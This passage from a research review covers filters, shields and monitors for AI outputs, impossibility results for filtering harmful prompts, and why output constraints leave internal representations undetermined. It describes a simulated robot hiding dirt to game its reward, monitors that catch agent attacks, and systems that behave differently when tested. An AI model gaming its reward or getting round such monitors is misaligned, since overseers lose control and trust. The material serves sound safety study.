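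Eight people then tried to guess the words. They succeeded with 38.1 percent of the masked descriptions (about 24 of 63) and 23.4 percent of the prompted ones (about 15 of 64). Candussio and colleagues suggest that a mask pushes a model towards more precise paraphrases, while a prompt makes its descriptions cautious and therefore vague. The difference in scores could be due to chance, and descriptions that leaked the target may have raised the masked score. But the ordering was the same when Gemma was the guesser. The target was among its ten most likely answers for 11 percent of its own prompted descriptions, about 17 percent of the masked ones and 25 percent of those written without a ban.

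People did much better at the same game. When they took time to write their descriptions, other people guessed 85 percent of the words. By contrast, a masked description of semolina as a small and often salty drop of liquid, such as a tear, obeyed every rule but was useless as a clue.

Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the banned concepts inside Gemma by altering the activity of a hidden layer. Only 55.7 percent of the resulting descriptions obeyed the rules, and nearly half of those shown to people switched into other languages.

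### Undecidable properties of programs

Could a cleverer filter enforce a constraint on meaning directly? Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can do so exactly. They call constraints on meaning semantic and constraints on form syntactic. Their first argument concerns the programs that language models write:

1. A provider wants to permit or forbid each program according to what it does when it runs.
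2. The provider permits some behaviours and forbids others.
3. The filter must give the right answer for every possible program.
4. By Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no algorithm can do this.

The drug pump example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a filter could determine, for any program, whether it ever orders an overdose. If we add a last line that orders 13 units to any program Q that has nothing to do with dosing, the new program orders an overdose if and only if Q finishes. The filter could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in general.

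The third premise is the most open to question, because a filter that may reject harmless programs doesn't have to decide every case. It can pass only the programs it proves safe. Shields with coarse abstractions may likewise block safe actions. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and produce outputs of limited length, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

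Their second theorem covers outputs of limited length. It has three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its output on request.
- The recipient may be able to reverse a transformation that the filter does not know.
- A transformed text counts as forbidden if the recipient can recover a forbidden text from it.

The filter must therefore permit either every output or none, because any output could stand for a forbidden one. The theorem assumes that this mere possibility is enough reason to forbid an output, so a provider who tolerates a small risk does not have to accept the conclusion. Glukhov and colleagues add that attackers usually don't know which outputs are permitted, and that the theorem does not cover filters that examine the prompt along with the output.

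Several permitted outputs can also add up to a forbidden result, a difficulty that affects constraints on form as well. At a level of 10, an order for 7 units is permitted, but two such orders carried out together take the patient to 19. A shield avoids this by updating its state after every action, but a filter that examines each output separately cannot.

### What cryptography implies about filters

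A filter may also fail because the check would take too much computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a powerful, untrusted model and a filter whose designers can query the model but cannot inspect its weights. The filter has to accept innocent prompts, and the paper assumes there are many different ones.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem states that for any source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which take little time to create but a set, much larger amount of computation to solve. They justify the limit on the filter's speed by asking why anyone would use the untrusted model if the filter were just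 as capable.

Other versions change what the filter can do and what the theorem assumes. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

| Filter | Its computing time | Further condition | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects prompts | Much less than the model's | None | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Rejects prompts | Any polynomial time | The model shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions, easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist |
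| Rejects prompts | Any polynomial time | The model has a public key, which the filter also knows | Public-key encryption exists |
| Rejects outputs | Polynomial, possibly more than the model's | Neither the model nor the filter can query the true measure of harm | Time-lock puzzles exist |

A fifth theorem extends the result to filters that rewrite prompts, if there are watermarks that survive the same kinds of rewriting.

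All of these worst-case results prove that filtering fails for some models, but they don't estimate how often ordinary training would produce one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but they reply that weaknesses cryptographers once considered artificial have later caused real losses, including the theft of more than 60 million dollars from Ethereum contracts in 2016. This is a good reason to be cautious with a model from an untrusted supplier, but it is weaker evidence about a model whose developer controls the training.

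The theorem about outputs also assumes a kind of harm that is hard to compute. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. An overdose is easy to recognize once the level is known, so the theorem doesn't apply to a shield or a projection layer on the pump.

### Sets small enough to check in full

Glukhov and colleagues describe how to avoid both of their theorems by permitting only a small set of outputs that people have approved in advance. An email assistant, for example, could answer only with templates such as "[sender] requests a meeting on [date]". A language model would choose the template, and separate software would handle the contents of the slots. The provider can examine every template and its effect on any tool that receives it. A transformed version of a forbidden text is also extremely unlikely to match one of the templates.

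If the provider restricts the prompts in the same way and makes generation deterministic, it can replace the model with a lookup table. The main theorem of Ball and colleagues then no longer applies, because it requires a large variety of innocent prompts.

With whole-number levels from 0 to 12 and whole-number doses from 0 to 10, the pump has 143 combinations of level and dose. A pharmacist could check them all in an afternoon. Glukhov and colleagues stress that allowing only approved outputs makes a system less useful, because the approved set also excludes most harmless outputs. They also warn that checking every combination of several inputs and outputs may take too much work. Even a complete check of the dosing table would not establish that an order names the right patient.

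### When a proxy bounds the real aim

Designers often can't measure what they care about while the system runs, so they reward or limit a proxy, something measurable that tends to correlate with it. Usually nobody knows how far the two can diverge. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, builds a case where the difference can be calculated exactly.

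A simulated robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It can pick up one unit of dirt at a time and take it to a bin, or it can hide the dirt under a rug. The proxy is the increase in the number of cells that look clean to a sensor. The true score is the number of units in the bin. The cost is the number of units that the robot covers, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Each unit of dirt contributes to these totals as follows:

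| What the robot does with the unit | Proxy | True score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Still carries it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the proxy equals the true score plus the cost, so the same holds for the totals. If some mechanism keeps the cost at or below K in every episode, then

true score ≥ proxy − K

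also holds in every episode, not only on average. One could enforce K = 1 simply by masking the cover action, because the robot can't carry more than one unit. If the sensor then reported four newly clean cells, at least three units would have to be in the bin. A robot that does nothing also respects the cap, but its proxy is 0 and the bound promises nothing.

Osei's experiment subtracted a fixed penalty of 2 for each unit of cost during training and did not test a hard cap. A robot trained on the proxy alone covered two units and delivered none, while the penalized robot covered none and delivered two. Osei describes the penalized robot's policy as free of abandoned dirt but also reports a cost of 1 for it. Since that robot covered nothing, the cost must be a unit it was still carrying at the end. The first robot's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Its final sensor reading of 23 is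 3 more than the 20 cells that looked clean at the start, but Osei's check of the identity uses an increase of 2. This slip does not affect the proof, which follows from the table.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the penalty than for the identity. It used one layout, and the penalized robot trained for longer. Half of each of its training batches came from demonstrations of honest delivery. In an earlier version, the software overwrote these demonstrations during training, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the unpenalized robot.

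The bound holds only if the cost covers every way of improving the sensor reading without delivering dirt. Osei could list them all because the simulation has only six actions. A robot in a real home might push dirt under the sofa or block the sensor. This would raise the proxy without adding to the true score or the cost, so the inequality would fail.

### Facts missing from the record

Even a formal rule about an agent's past actions can't be checked if nobody recorded the relevant facts. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this with three public collections of recorded agent behaviour. They wrote five rules in a temporal logic that can refer to data and elapsed time. Each rule requires earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting data, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out or operating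 a device. A monitoring program then checked the recordings without running any agent.

In recordings from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the monitor raised an alarm in 70.1 percent of successful attacks but also in 29.3 percent of harmless runs. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, so the rule "no payment without approval" prohibited every payment, and a list of forbidden action types would have given the same results. The other two collections of recordings contained approvals in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. None of the three collections included the time of each action, so the monitor could not check rules such as "no second dose within six hours".

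Adding a field for approvals would not be enough. In each AgentDojo run, the user sends only one message, at the start, so they never get the chance to approve anything. τ-bench requires its customer service agents to ask before changing anything, and Kekatos and colleagues found that the user had given permission before the change in 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs.

More specific rules worked better where the recordings contained the necessary facts. One rule flagged a transfer only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data. On GPT-4o's banking tasks, it reduced alarms in harmless runs from 44 to 24 percent, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell in 700 runs pooled across models.

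Such a rule is only as reliable as the record it checks, and outsiders can write some of the text in that record. Kekatos and colleagues therefore accept a payee only if the agent's own lookup returned the name. In their tests, this restriction left detection and false alarms unchanged. They also propose twelve fields for future recordings, including the time, the data source, any approval, and the state before and after each action.

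### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend formal guarantees from pumps and payments to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification within the world model. A shield for the pump is a small example, with the equation x/2 + u as its world model, the limit of 12 as its specification and the algorithm that finds the safe doses as its verifier.

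Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence, because testers may miss a failure, conditions change after deployment, and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. They cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release. Users got around its precautions within a day. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

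Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally in a specification, and suggest using several specifications at once or a probability distribution over them. The world model may be even harder to write. Their definition requires it to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which for a general assistant includes whatever people do after reading its answers. If several specifications all rely on a world model that omits an effect, none of them will protect against it.

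Ball and colleagues object to a related proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which a trustworthy AI without goals of its own checks the actions of other systems. Their theorem about outputs implies that even a stronger checker can miss harmful outputs. They also question why anyone would use the other system if the trustworthy AI is just as capable. Finally, they argue that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to find out how harmful it is.

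The theorem is less of an obstacle for a gatekeeper that accepts only outputs with a proof of safety. It doesn't need to distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones, since it rejects both if they come without a proof. Checking a proof is also usually much easier than finding one, so the gatekeeper can be far simpler than the system whose outputs it checks. But it might reject nearly everything useful in areas where nobody can supply a good world model, and the proofs it accepts are only as reliable as the world model and specification they rely on.

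The largest test of these ideas is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann calls timely international agreement on this "less likely" and shifts the aim to making society more resilient.

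ARIA also moved £18 million from training AI models for the task to building tools for modelling and verification. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without a dedicated team. ARIA's funding page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, lists the original plan for a general-purpose workflow as cancelled. The general version of the approach therefore remains undemonstrated, but this does not refute the approach, since the plan changed partly because of faster progress in AI.

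The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the object to verify is often a program and its specification can refer to the program's own behaviour. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. The programme also plans monitors that check whether observations still fit the world model. In a hospital, such a monitor could detect a patient with weak kidneys, whose level would be higher than x/2 + u predicts, but not an order for the wrong patient, whose level would change exactly as the equation predicts.

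## Why output constraints do not determine internal representations

An output constraint limits what a network produces, but many different internal computations can produce the same outputs. The pharmacist's check of the pump's cap therefore stays valid when the manufacturer replaces the network, and it does not show how either network computes a dose.

### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

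1. Whether a network meets an output constraint depends only on which outputs it gives for which inputs.
2. For every network with a hidden layer, there are other weights that give exactly the same output for every input.
3. Some of these other weights produce different hidden activity.
4. So the fact that a network meets a constraint does not determine its internal representation. Even a complete record of its outputs would not.

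Suppose the right dose of a drug is 2 units for every 10 kilograms of body weight, and x is the weight in tens of kilograms. One network computes h = x and then y = 2h. Another computes h = 10x and then y = 0.2h. Both give a 40-kilogram patient 8 units, but the hidden value h is 4 in the first and 40 in the second. Because the two networks give the same dose at every weight, any limit on the dose that one satisfies is also satisfied by the other.

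These two networks differ only in the units of h, but larger differences are just as easy to construct. For example, the network could take the patient's age as a second input and have an extra hidden neuron that copies the age, with an outgoing weight of zero. This neuron would not affect the dose, but anyone who read the hidden layer could recover the patient's age.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, list several ways to change a ReLU network without changing its outputs. An engineer can swap two neurons, replace one neuron with two copies that each have outgoing weights half as large, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

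The conclusion applies to inferences from outputs. A particular network has definite internals, and an engineer with access to its weights can investigate them by other means.

### Every best solution of a linear network

Braun and colleagues work out how much freedom the hidden layer has in a network with two layers of weights and no ReLU step, where h = W₁x and y = W₂h. A pair W₁, W₂ is optimal if it minimizes the average squared error on the training data. Part of this freedom is that, for any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ turns h into Qh and leaves y unchanged. For example, Q = 10I turns h into 10h.

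Their theorem describes all of the optimal solutions. It divides each input into a relevant part, which the best prediction uses, an irrelevant part, which occurs in the training data but doesn't affect the prediction, and an unobserved part, which is zero throughout the training data. Every optimal solution then has the form

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

W₂ = U√S Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ₃(I − HH⁺)

Here USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the smallest matrix that makes the best linear prediction, and Q can be any matrix of the right size with linearly independent columns. Multiplying the two first terms gives U√S Q⁺Q√S Vᵀ. Since Q⁺Q is the identity, this equals USVᵀ for every such Q.

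The dosing example, where weight x₁ is relevant and age x₂ is irrelevant, illustrates the other terms. One optimal network has hidden values (x₁, 0) and computes y = 2h₁. Another has hidden values (x₁ + 3x₂, x₂) and computes y = 2h₁ − 6h₂, which also equals 2x₁. The term Γ₁Pᵢ mixes age into the hidden layer, and Ψ supplies the −6 that cancels it. The theorem requires that such a correction exist, because if the second neuron did not encode age, no readout could remove it from the first.

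Γ₂Pᵤ sets the response to the unobserved part of an input, and Γ₃(I − HH⁺) reads from hidden directions that no training input activates. Neither term affects the outputs on the training data, but both can cause two optimal networks to give different outputs on new inputs.

To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues took a task in which the network has to place items in a hierarchy and chose a solution whose hidden representations form the shape of an elephant when plotted. The network still solves the task perfectly. Researchers often compare representations by calculating HᵀH, which records how similar the hidden activity is for each pair of inputs. In an ordinary network that learned this task, one would hope to find similar activity for items close together in the hierarchy, but the similarities in the elephant network reflect the elephant shape rather than the hierarchy.

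The theorem makes no assumption about the structure of the training data, but it requires the hidden layer to have at least as many neurons as the input or the output, whichever is smaller. It does not establish which solution training will find, and an elephant-shaped representation would not arise by accident.

No comparable description exists for ReLU networks, but Braun and colleagues also reshaped the hidden activity of one. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then used an augmented Lagrangian to make its hidden activity for 1,024 images look like a picture of two elephants, under the constraint that the predicted digit stay the same for every training image. This result is slightly weaker than the theorem because the scores behind the predicted digits could change. The exact changes described above, such as adding neurons with no outgoing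 weight, preserve every output, and they also destroyed the original pattern of similarities.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The elephants are deliberate constructions, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that nobody designed to have particular hidden layers. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws a single image that shows the network's whole behaviour. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so its activity can be shown as an image too.

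The first network comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking favourites from 15 at a time. An algorithm then made random changes to the networks that generated those favourites. One line of images ended in a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in standard layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layout from new random weights, using 100,000 steps of conventional gradient descent on all 65,536 pixels of the skull image.

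The paper describes the two skulls as effectively identical, so both networks would satisfy any limit on the colours or both would violate it. The networks' hidden neurons look very different. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two sides of the image become symmetric only at the output.

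Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights and watched the image change. In the Picbreeder network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the skull in ways that don't correspond to anything recognizable. Further training also changes weights, so two networks with the same outputs may respond quite differently to the same update.

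Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network contains the same orderly features, spread over combinations of neurons instead of single ones. The network remained disorderly both when they looked at the main directions of variation in each layer and when they varied the weights in random directions. They found the same contrast with images of a butterfly and an apple. Conventional training also produced similar disorder in networks that used only ReLU steps.

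Kumar and colleagues call their experiment a toy case, and their position paper is meant to start a discussion about large models. Three images are too few to show how often conventional training produces such disorder. But the experiment does show that conventional training can produce a network whose internals are unlike those of another network that gives practically the same output on every input.

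Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is weaker. In all three trials of each question, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that it used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 gets both right. They point out that this could mean either that one general procedure has replaced the separate ones or that the separate ones now cover more cases, and correct answers alone can't show which.

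### What each method does to the hidden layers

In constrained decoding, the mask acts on the logits, after the network has computed its hidden states. For the same prompt and text so far, the hidden states are therefore identical with and without the mask. When the pump's model has written "1", its logit for "2" is 4.55 in both cases, and the mask only stops the decoder from choosing it. Later hidden states can differ because the network reads different text.

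A shield that corrects a finished policy works in the same way. If the policy proposes 9 units and the shield gives 7, the network's activity at that step is the same as it would have been without the shield. Only the next drug level changes. (What a policy learns if the shield is there during training, and what it does once somebody removes the shield, are matters for experiment.)

A projection layer makes a network's internals harder to infer because it discards the raw output, so more networks become indistinguishable by their final outputs. For example, an engineer could change the network, including its hidden layers if necessary, so that its raw output for a patient at a level of 4 is 400 units instead of 11, and the pump would still give 10.

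Training under a constraint changes the weights and therefore the hidden layers, but the training objective doesn't specify what those layers should represent. The expected reward and cost in the Lagrangian depend on the network only through its action probabilities, so two networks with the same policy get the same value, however different they are inside. Which one training produces depends on things like the starting weights and the optimizer. A pump policy that has learned to stay below 12 may predict the next drug level internally, or it may have learned to give small doses to the kinds of patients in the simulator without predicting anything.

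### When the probabilities match exactly

Language models reveal more than a pump does, because they compute a probability for every token. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, set out a known theorem that limits the non-uniqueness argument. Write f(x) for the last hidden state after the text x, a list of M numbers. The model also has a vector g(y) for each token y, and the token's logit is the product f(x)·g(y). Comparing each token with a reference token y₀ gives

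log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

Each token gives one equation for the M unknown numbers in f(x). If M of the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, the equations determine f(x) once the vectors g are known. The theorem also assumes that the hidden states vary in all M directions. Under these conditions, if a second model with hidden states f′(x) gives exactly the same probabilities for every text and token, then f(x) = Af′(x), where the invertible matrix A is the same for all texts. Nielsen and colleagues note that such conditions are easy to meet, since a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and M is usually in the thousands.

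The only differences left in the last hidden layer are therefore linear, such as the change from x to 10x. The neuron that stores the age without using it cannot exist there, because the token vectors would not use its direction, but it could still exist in an earlier layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe the equivalent question for earlier layers as an open problem.

A constraint fixes far less than the theorem requires. A mask determines which tokens get probability zero, but not the relative probabilities of the others. It also hides some of the evidence. After the "1" in the pump example, the mask allows only "0" and the end token, so someone who sees only the masked probabilities can calculate one ratio, which gives one equation for M unknowns.

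Nearly equal output probabilities also do not guarantee similar internal representations. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models in which one token gets almost all of the probability after each text. They then reassign the vectors among the tokens and move the hidden states to match. The most likely token after every text stays the same. The small probabilities of the other tokens change, but they contribute little to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one series, as the token vectors grew from length 3 to length 18, the divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity between their hidden states, which can reach 1, never exceeded 0.001.

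Nielsen and colleagues trained two image classifiers with nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18. One placed its representations of trucks between those of cars and ships, and the other placed them between those of cars and horses. This is evidence that networks can perform about equally well with different representations. But the classifiers' output probabilities differed, with a divergence of about 1.1, so the result doesn't show whether networks with nearly equal probabilities can also have different representations. The two classifiers' last hidden layers also had only two units each, which leaves little room to represent ten kinds of object.

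Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between models, and models that are close by this measure must have similar representations. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between representations is at most 2Mε. This bound is informative only when it is below 1, so models with M = 1,000 would need an ε below 0.0005. Even their image classifiers, with M = 2, were not close enough for the bound to be informative.

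### Small weights and noise

Real networks are not a random sample of the solutions that fit, and some common training pressures narrow the choice considerably. Braun and colleagues' theory identifies which pressures have this effect.

Robustness to noise in the weights is one. In the first example, the two weights are 1 and 2 in one network and 10 and 0.2 in the other. Suppose either weight is off by 0.1. The dose then changes as follows:

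| First weight | Second weight | Error from the first weight | Error from the second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2x | 0.1x |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.02x | 1x |
| √2 | √2 | 0.14x | 0.14x |

The expected squared error is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 5, about 100 and 4 for the three networks. The balanced network in the last row has the lowest possible sum, shared only by the network with both signs reversed. Braun and colleagues prove that, in general, the solutions most robust to weight noise are those that minimise ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X contains the training inputs. These solutions carry no irrelevant information, such as the age. Their hidden layers can still differ by a rotation or reflection, but the training data determine the similarity matrix HᵀH.

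Minimizing ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² also determines the similarity matrix, but the result is generally different. Many training procedures penalize large weights, and Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent may favour small weights even without a penalty. This could explain why trained networks often do reflect the structure of their task.

A linear network does not need orderly representations to handle noisy inputs or do well on new data. The effect of input noise and the error on new data both depend only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for all three networks in the table. Testing a linear network's outputs on noisy or new inputs therefore does not help identify its hidden layer.

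Experiments with ReLU networks agreed with this. Braun and colleagues took eight trained digit classifiers and made versions that gave the same outputs but had rescaled, duplicated or useless extra neurons. With hardly any noise in the weights, the test error did not change. As the noise increased, the altered versions deteriorated faster than the originals, although the duplicated neurons partly averaged the noise away.

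The noise or the penalty on weights limits which internal representations a trained network can have, but an output constraint supplies neither. A developer who relies on small weights to rule out hidden information about age needs evidence that the network is close to the minimum, and the fact that its outputs stay within the dose limit is not evidence of that.

### Do trained networks converge?

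In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks approach one shared representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. If a strong form of this were true, one could learn about a new network's internal representations by studying an old network.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the evidence for convergence was an artefact of network size. Wide layers tend to look similar by chance when there are few inputs to compare. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deep networks. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's inputs so that they no longer matched the other's, and counted only similarity above what the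 shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence in measures of overall similarity then disappeared.

An input's neighbours in a network are the ten inputs with the most similar hidden activity. Two networks can be compared by counting how many neighbours they share for each input. With 1,001 inputs, chance alone would give an overlap of 1 percent. After the correction, the overlap between vision and language models was still significant, and it increased as the models became more capable. The distances between neighbours did not show the same agreement.

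*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the agreement is only local. It tests this by linking all the inputs into one network with the smallest total length and checking whether two models produce the same links. Larger models agreed on these links too. When the links also had to have similar lengths, agreement weakened, and under a strict standard it hardly grew with capability. Two representations can have the same links but with different lengths. For example, h = x and h = x³ both link patients in a chain from the lightest to the heaviest, but the heavy patients are much farther apart in the second.

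This is good evidence that shared data and training produce real similarities between networks. It is weaker evidence about any particular network, because the scores average over many inputs and do not show whether one model also stores a patient's age. Similar representations don't guarantee similar outputs either. Braun and colleagues point out that the layers after a representation can change what a network does while the representation stays the same.

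### Constraining the hidden states

Output constraints leave a network's internal representations open, but an engineer can constrain those too by putting a projection layer after a hidden layer. The projection could keep every value in that layer between 0 and 1 for all inputs and weights, guaranteed by construction as it is for outputs.

A constraint that keeps a hidden activation h between 0 and 1 limits its value but does not determine what it represents. Suppose x is a patient's weight in tens of kilograms, from 0 to 12, and the correct output is 2x. One network can compute h = x/12 and another h = 1 − x/12, and both satisfy the constraint. A high h means a heavy patient in the first network and a light one in the second. The next layer can compute y = 24h in the first network and y = 24 − 24h in the second, so both output 2x.

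Tighter limits can keep some information out of the hidden layers. If the linear dosing network has a single hidden neuron, that neuron cannot carry the age, because no other neuron can cancel it before the output. This argument fails for nonlinear layers, because one neuron's value can encode two numbers that a later layer can separate.

A designer could also require a neuron to equal a known quantity, such as measured body weight. This fixes the meaning of that neuron wherever the measurement is available. The other neurons are still unconstrained, and the network might compute the dose from them and ignore the constrained one.

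*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version, in which constraints define the internal mechanisms themselves. Each mechanism has an energy function that is low for permitted combinations of internal variables, and the model settles where the total energy is lowest. Giving every other value infinite energy fixes a variable at the chosen value. A further penalty applies when a mechanism depends on variables that should not affect it. Thomas argues that experiments on observable variables alone are not enough to identify the internal mechanisms, because different mechanisms can produce the same results in every such experiment. The proposal is mathematical, and Thomas leaves tests to future work.

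Attempts to control content inside a language model have so far been crude. In the guessing game with banned words, altering a hidden layer worked far less well than applying a mask.

### Stored information and used information

A network can hold information that never reaches its output. In the linear dosing network with hidden values (x₁ + 3x₂, x₂), the hidden layer contains the age, which cancels out of every dose. Similarly, a masked language model computes logits at each step for forbidden tokens that never appear in the text.

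It is harder to establish whether a trained language model holds a particular piece of information that does not appear in its output. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict the information from hidden activity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes two claims that are easily confused when interpreting probing results: that the information has formed in the hidden state, so that a linear probe can read it, and that the network uses it to produce the output. Testing the second claim requires an intervention, changing the hidden state in a specified way and observing the effect on the output. In the dosing network, a probe would predict the age with perfect accuracy, though the age has no effect on the dose.

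A probe's failure to find information is also ambiguous. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports a test, with preregistered criteria, of whether a probe could use a language model's activity to decode the state belonging to an option the model had not chosen. In the main comparison, which used 293 pairs of cases, the probe did hardly better than chance and much worse than a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice, although the model had passed a test of competence at the task. The information may not have been accessible in the activity under those conditions, or it may have been there in a form the probe could not decode.

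Neither kind of result follows from an output constraint. A provider who masks a patient's name in every answer ensures that the name does not appear in the text. The provider would need evidence from inside the model to claim that it no longer represents the patient, and a failed probe would be weak evidence.

### Explaining a constrained decision

An output constraint explains some things about a decision. If a doctor asks why the pump gave 10 units rather than 12 to a patient at level 4, the cap is a complete answer. Any raw dose of 10 or more would have led to the same result. But the cap cannot explain why the network computed such a high raw dose, or why it gave another patient at the same level only 6.

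Answering those questions requires examining the network, and the constraint can hide the effects of changes inside it. Suppose an engineer suspects that the network uses age to set the dose, and changes the hidden activity that encodes age to see whether the dose responds. If the raw dose rises from 11 to 15, the projection layer still returns 10, and an engineer who looks only at the final dose may wrongly conclude that age makes no difference. The engineer has to check the raw output instead or, with constrained decoding, the logits before the mask is applied.

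If the manufacturer retrains the network, the proof of the dose limit still holds, but an explanation found this way may not, even if every dose stays the same. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a decoder that read information from the hidden layer of a linear network. As they moved the weights among solutions with identical outputs, the decoder quickly lost accuracy. A hospital that monitors the pump's hidden activity would have to retest the monitor after each update.

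A designer might instead require the network to output reasons for the dose, for instance in an extra field of the dose record. Constrained decoding can guarantee that this field exists and contains text. But the reasons are also an output, and networks that compute the dose in different ways can produce the same reasons.

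## What a policy has learned when its constraint is removed

Suppose two pumps each give 7 units to a patient at a level of 10. The first pump's policy proposed 7 units, while the second's proposed 9 and its shield lowered the dose to 7. Both patients end at 12, and the dose records are identical. Without the shields, the first patient would still end at 12, but the second would end at 14.

The first pump's policy has learned the limit, whereas only the shield enforces it in the second. Engineers can tell these cases apart by running the policy with the same weights but without the constraint. They can remove shields, masks and projection layers for this test because these are separate from the rest of the network. Lagrangian training adds no separate component to remove, so any restraint the resulting policy shows in use is learned.

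### Snake with and without a shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes the most direct experiment, which used a two-player version of the game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a network of corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. At every crossing, the shield calculated for each corridor the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the next 15 steps, and blocked the corridors where that probability was above a threshold.

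The learner was a deep Q-network, trained for 270,000 steps. It received 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. These rewards encouraged it to take risks by attacking the other snake. Könighofer and colleagues trained it in four ways: without a shield, with a strict shield (threshold 0.01), and with two "informed" shields that also deducted 100 points for every blocked action. They then tested each policy in 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

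| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Shield, threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Shield with penalties, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Shield with penalties, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, the policies performed almost equally well, and luck could explain the differences. The snake never lost through a collision, only when its opponent finished its apples first. Without the shield, the policy trained under the strict shield won 172 fewer games than the one trained without any shield, far too many for luck in the games to explain. All the shielded learners had earned more reward during training than the unshielded one, which suggested the opposite ranking.

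The table covers one trained policy per row, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary across training runs. But Könighofer and colleagues also tested the policies with no shield active every 10,000 training steps, and the policy trained without a shield again committed fewer safety violations. The pattern was similar for a more cautious agent on another map.

### Why blocked actions can still look attractive

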